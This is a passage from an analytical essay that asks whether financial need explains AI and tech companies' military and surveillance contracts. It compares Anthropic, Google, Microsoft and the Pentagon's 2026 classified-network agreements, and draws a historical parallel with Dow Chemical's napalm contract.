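As the cash explanation predicts, Anthropic made both decisions soon after raising money. It announced the Chinese ban in the same week as its $13 billion funding round, and it refused the Pentagon two weeks after its $30 billion round. But these are only two cases, and Anthropic did not choose the Pentagon's deadline. It has also never faced a similar demand while short of money, so nobody knows how it would respond.

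Anthropic's record on releasing powerful models is more mixed. In April 2026 it limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was exceptionally good at hacking. These organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model from everyone else, although it would have been hard to sell widely anyway because it needs a lot of scarce computing power.

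On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had announced eight days earlier that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so it might have timed the release partly to show investors growth. It may equally have needed those two months to build the safeguards, and rivals were also releasing stronger models.

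Selling such a model widely gave the government another way to put pressure on Anthropic. Fortune reported that within a week of the launch, the company had sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against a new export control. Hegseth used the occasion to say that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

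## Google and Microsoft: the same contracts without the need for cash

Google and Microsoft pay for AI mainly with profits from advertising, software and cloud computing (renting out computing power and storage over the internet). If losses push labs towards controversial customers, we would expect these two companies to have turned down more of them than OpenAI or xAI did. Both have refused some, but Google supplies the Pentagon on terms that look looser than OpenAI's, and Israeli military intelligence stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud until journalists exposed the practice.

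### How much cash they have

Microsoft made an operating profit of $45.9 billion on revenue of $92.3 billion in the three months to September 2026, according to its *FY27 Q1*. It also returned $10.2 billion to shareholders. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the company's capital spending, most of it for AI, was $45.2 billion that quarter and should reach about $170 billion for the calendar year. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft's operations brought in $136.2 billion of cash, about twice what it spent on property and equipment. That gap has since narrowed, but Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, still expects free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) to stay positive through June 2027.

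Google's parent company, Alphabet, is under more strain. The figures in the table are in billions of dollars and come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and Gerut (2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Operating cash flow for the first two quarters is calculated from their totals.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
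|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 45.8 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Capital spending | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow | +10.1 | –5.9 | –9.1 |

Alphabet has been burning cash since the spring, and its third-quarter burn was not far below OpenAI's average of about $11 billion a quarter this year. That quarter it also borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. Those commitments equal about two years of Alphabet's revenue, while Anthropic's equal about 13 years of its own.

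Alphabet is burning cash, but it is not short of money in the way a startup can be. It could stop burning cash by building data centres more slowly, and investors readily fund it. In June it announced it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares. It had dropped its ban on weapons work more than a year before the first quarter in which it burned cash.

Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon during that first negative quarter, but the Pentagon's 2025 award to Google was worth at most $200 million, about ten hours of Alphabet's capital spending at the time.

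### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video to help choose targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it in 2018 and several resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google let the contract expire.

That June, Google also published a set of AI principles, in which it promised not to build weapons, other technology mainly intended to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. But it said it would continue to help armed forces with tasks such as cybersecurity and training.

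Maven was worth only a few million dollars, but emails leaked in 2018 showed that Google staff expected it might grow to $250 million a year. That October, Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract.

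Alphabet made a profit of $30.7 billion in 2018. Even the full $1 billion a year from the cloud contract would have been less than 1% of Alphabet's revenue, so the company could easily afford to refuse it. The refusal fits the cash explanation, but that explanation also predicts that Google would keep refusing as it got richer.

### Why Google dropped the bans

Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Its annual profit had more than tripled since 2018, to about $100 billion.

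Demis Hassabis, head of the company's AI lab Google DeepMind, and senior executive James Manyika explained the change in a blog post. They pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. In the new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer listed uses it would refuse.

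Competition with other labs may have mattered as much as competition with China. OpenAI and Anthropic had relaxed their rules on government work in 2024, and Meta had opened its models to the US military that November. Google also had good reason to want friendly relations with Washington. President Trump had taken office two weeks before Google's announcement, and the Justice Department had won a ruling in 2024 that the company illegally monopolised internet search.

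Google was rebuilding its military business before it changed the principles. In December 2022 it won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud programme, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In July 2025 it received the same Pentagon award as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Google's contract required it to brief officials on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and to lead seminars on responsible AI, according to documents The Intercept obtained.

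### Google's classified agreement

Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The same day, more than 600 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work, because Google cannot see what the military does with a model on a network cut off from the internet. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the employees included more than 20 directors and vice presidents.

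The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" but states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) quotes legal experts as saying that this language places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

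Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had analysed OpenAI's agreement, thought Google's was more permissive. OpenAI seemed to have a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, but Google did not. Google has to change its safety filters if they stop the government from doing something lawful. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so the unpublished parts might weaken its guarantee.

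If the need for cash explained the contract terms, Google's would be stricter than OpenAI's, since Google could far more easily have turned the deal down. Public attention may explain why OpenAI's are stricter. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms after staff and customers objected, while Google's deal attracted less scrutiny. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues did not know about it.

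Google was more selective about one project. In February 2026 it withdrew from the drone-swarm contest, in which OpenAI was also competing, even though Google had advanced. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that it withdrew after an internal ethics review.

Google's wealth may have made this refusal easier, although a share of a $100 million prize would not have changed OpenAI's finances either. Google seems to distinguish between building a weapon and supplying a general model that someone else might use in one. That distinction is weaker on a classified network, where Google cannot see whether its model is being used in a weapon.

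Google defended the agreement on principle. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, told staff that "staying engaged with governments" would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). Google also mentioned its competitors, saying publicly that it was proud to be part of a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

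### Why the protest failed this time

The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, but Google did not change course. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and later left. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in, and that Hassabis maintained after the signing that the company's principles "haven't changed".

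Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director left over the military contracts in June. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori did the same in October.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said staff have less influence now because layoffs have weakened their bargaining position and because, after Maven, Google closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organise. On this account, Google's wealth meant it could afford to give up Maven, but it did so under pressure from staff, because it feared losing engineers who were hard to replace.

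DeepMind employees in London are trying to regain some of that influence through a union. On 12 November two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith and respects employees' right to decide. If the unions win, they will represent between 1,000 and 1,200 people.

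Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that union supporters want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially projects that would automate killing. Much of their concern began with the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had a closer and better-documented relationship with the Israeli military. In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation into Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency. They found that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

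Unit 8200 recorded and kept calls across a whole population, not just those of existing suspects as in ordinary wiretapping. An officer could therefore listen to the past conversations of someone who had only just come to the unit's attention. Sources in the unit told journalists that the recordings had helped to plan air strikes in Gaza. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio.

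The system began operating in 2022, after Unit 8200's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft said it had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after earlier reports about its work for the Israeli military, the company announced that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The August investigation led it to hire an outside law firm for a second review.

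On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the second review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith credited the Guardian with information Microsoft could not have obtained alone, because its privacy commitments prevent it from looking at customers' data.

Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources told the Guardian that it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If it did, Microsoft's decision made the surveillance less convenient but did not end it.

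Microsoft acted only when the press investigation made public detailed evidence of a breach of its terms. By then, employees had protested for more than a year, and Microsoft had fired several of them. More than 60 shareholders had also asked it to examine how customers used its products in war.

Money can hardly have delayed Microsoft's decision to cut off Unit 8200's service. Nobody has published what the unit paid, but leaked records showed that Israel's defence ministry bought at least $10 million of engineering support after October 2023. At its latest rate, Microsoft makes that much operating profit in about half an hour. Microsoft could easily afford to stop, but its wealth did not make it look harder at what the customer was doing. It relied on outsiders to discover this, as Hacking Team had with Ethiopia's use of its software. Microsoft then cut off the service, while Hacking Team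 began negotiating a new contract.

### The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI. Oracle joined hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". Anthropic, which had rejected similar terms, was not included. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with OpenAI, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

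These companies accepted the same broad standard at about the same time, but their finances differed enormously.

| Company | Finances near the time of the announcement |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Profit of about $120 billion in the year to January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Free cash flow of about $72 billion in the year to June 2025 |
| Amazon | Free cash flow of about $11 billion in 2025 |
| Google (Alphabet) | Free cash flow of about $10 billion in January–March 2026 |
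| Oracle | Profitable, but burned about $13 billion in the year to November 2025 |
| SpaceX | Burned about $9 billion in January–March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 |
| Reflection AI | Raised $2 billion in October 2025 and had released no model |

None of the companies at the top of the table refused, though they should have been more likely to if a shortage of cash decided who accepted. The one well-known refusal came from Anthropic, which was losing money early in the year.

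The comparison is weaker than it appears in the table. Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle mostly supply chips and computing, so an any-lawful-use clause may require less of them than of a lab whose usage policy forbids certain uses. The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, and some companies were still finalising their contracts when it made the announcement. The terms may also differ with each company's bargaining power.

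Reflection is the company that most plausibly needed money, or at least credibility. The Nvidia-backed startup had little to show investors except its staff and plans. A place on a Pentagon list beside Google and Microsoft could help it raise money and find other customers, much as Air Force awards helped some small companies attract venture capital. No public document shows that Reflection signed for this reason.

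Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about many of these gaps in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Warren (2026) requested the full text of every contract, an explanation of any differences between them, and the safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. If it had, Anthropic's refusal would look less like a stand on principles that its rivals lacked and more like a failed negotiation.

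Warren also asked whether other companies had negotiated without reaching an agreement. The published list includes only companies that accepted, so readers can't tell from it whether any rich company quietly refused.

Warren also asked why the Pentagon had chosen a startup with no public model, and whether officials had discussed it with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. Trump Jr. is a partner at 1789 Capital, which has invested in Reflection. Her questions are not evidence of favouritism, but political connections could also lead to a contract, whatever the supplier's cash position.

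### Dow Chemical and napalm

Profitable companies kept small, unpopular military contracts long before AI. In 1965 Dow Chemical began making napalm, a sticky burning gel that US aircraft dropped in Vietnam. The contract brought in at most about 0.5% of Dow's sales.

Students across the United States protested against Dow's recruiters, and in October 1967 police clashed with protesters at the University of Wisconsin. Dow had been known mainly for plastics and household products, but it became a symbol of the war. Its managers debated whether to stop making napalm and decided to continue, arguing that the company had a duty to supply soldiers whom an elected government had sent to fight. Dow stopped in 1969 after a competitor won the contract with a lower bid.

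Under the decision rule from earlier, Dow should have refused, because the profit was tiny, the damage to its reputation was large and it did not need the contract to raise money. Its managers accepted the damage anyway. They may have been protecting the company's standing with the government, but loyalty during a war is at least as plausible a motive. Karp gave a similar reason for Palantir's contracts, and OpenAI's leaders now make much the same argument.

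### Pressure from shareholders and cloud rivals

Rich companies face financial pressure too. Gerut reported that Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% after it published its third-quarter results in October 2026, erasing more than $280 billion of market value. Investors disliked the negative cash flow and the slowing growth of Google's search business. The lost value was 1,400 times the ceiling of Google's Pentagon award, so Google's executives have good reason to worry about what investors think.

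Part of the pressure on Google comes from its cloud business. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and investors were counting on that growth to make up for weaker advertising. Google competes for cloud customers with Microsoft and Amazon, which supply the Pentagon on classified networks. An agency that cannot use Google's AI for secret work might buy everything else from a rival too.

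Direct military revenue is too small to explain much about why Google accepted these contracts. An equal share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud programme would give Google at most $2.25 billion over several years, about what its cloud business takes in every week. Being designated a supply-chain risk, as Anthropic was, could have cost Google far more than the Pentagon's own orders, because many companies that use its cloud have defence contracts. This government pressure grows with the amount of business a company has to lose.

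Share prices don't predict these companies' choices well either. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so other shareholders could not have forced it to take military work. No one has comparable control of Microsoft, yet it cut off services to Unit 8200.

The objection is right in one respect, because Google and Microsoft can show how companies behave without a shortage of cash but not without financial pressure. If investors' demand for growth leads even very profitable companies to accept contested customers, a lab would probably face the same temptation after it stopped losing money.

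Alphabet was still generating spare cash when it left the drone-swarm contest because of an ethics review. It expects its capital spending to rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027, which would make it rely more on outside investors. If it considers a similar project next year, its decision may be a better test of whether the ethics review can still stop such work.
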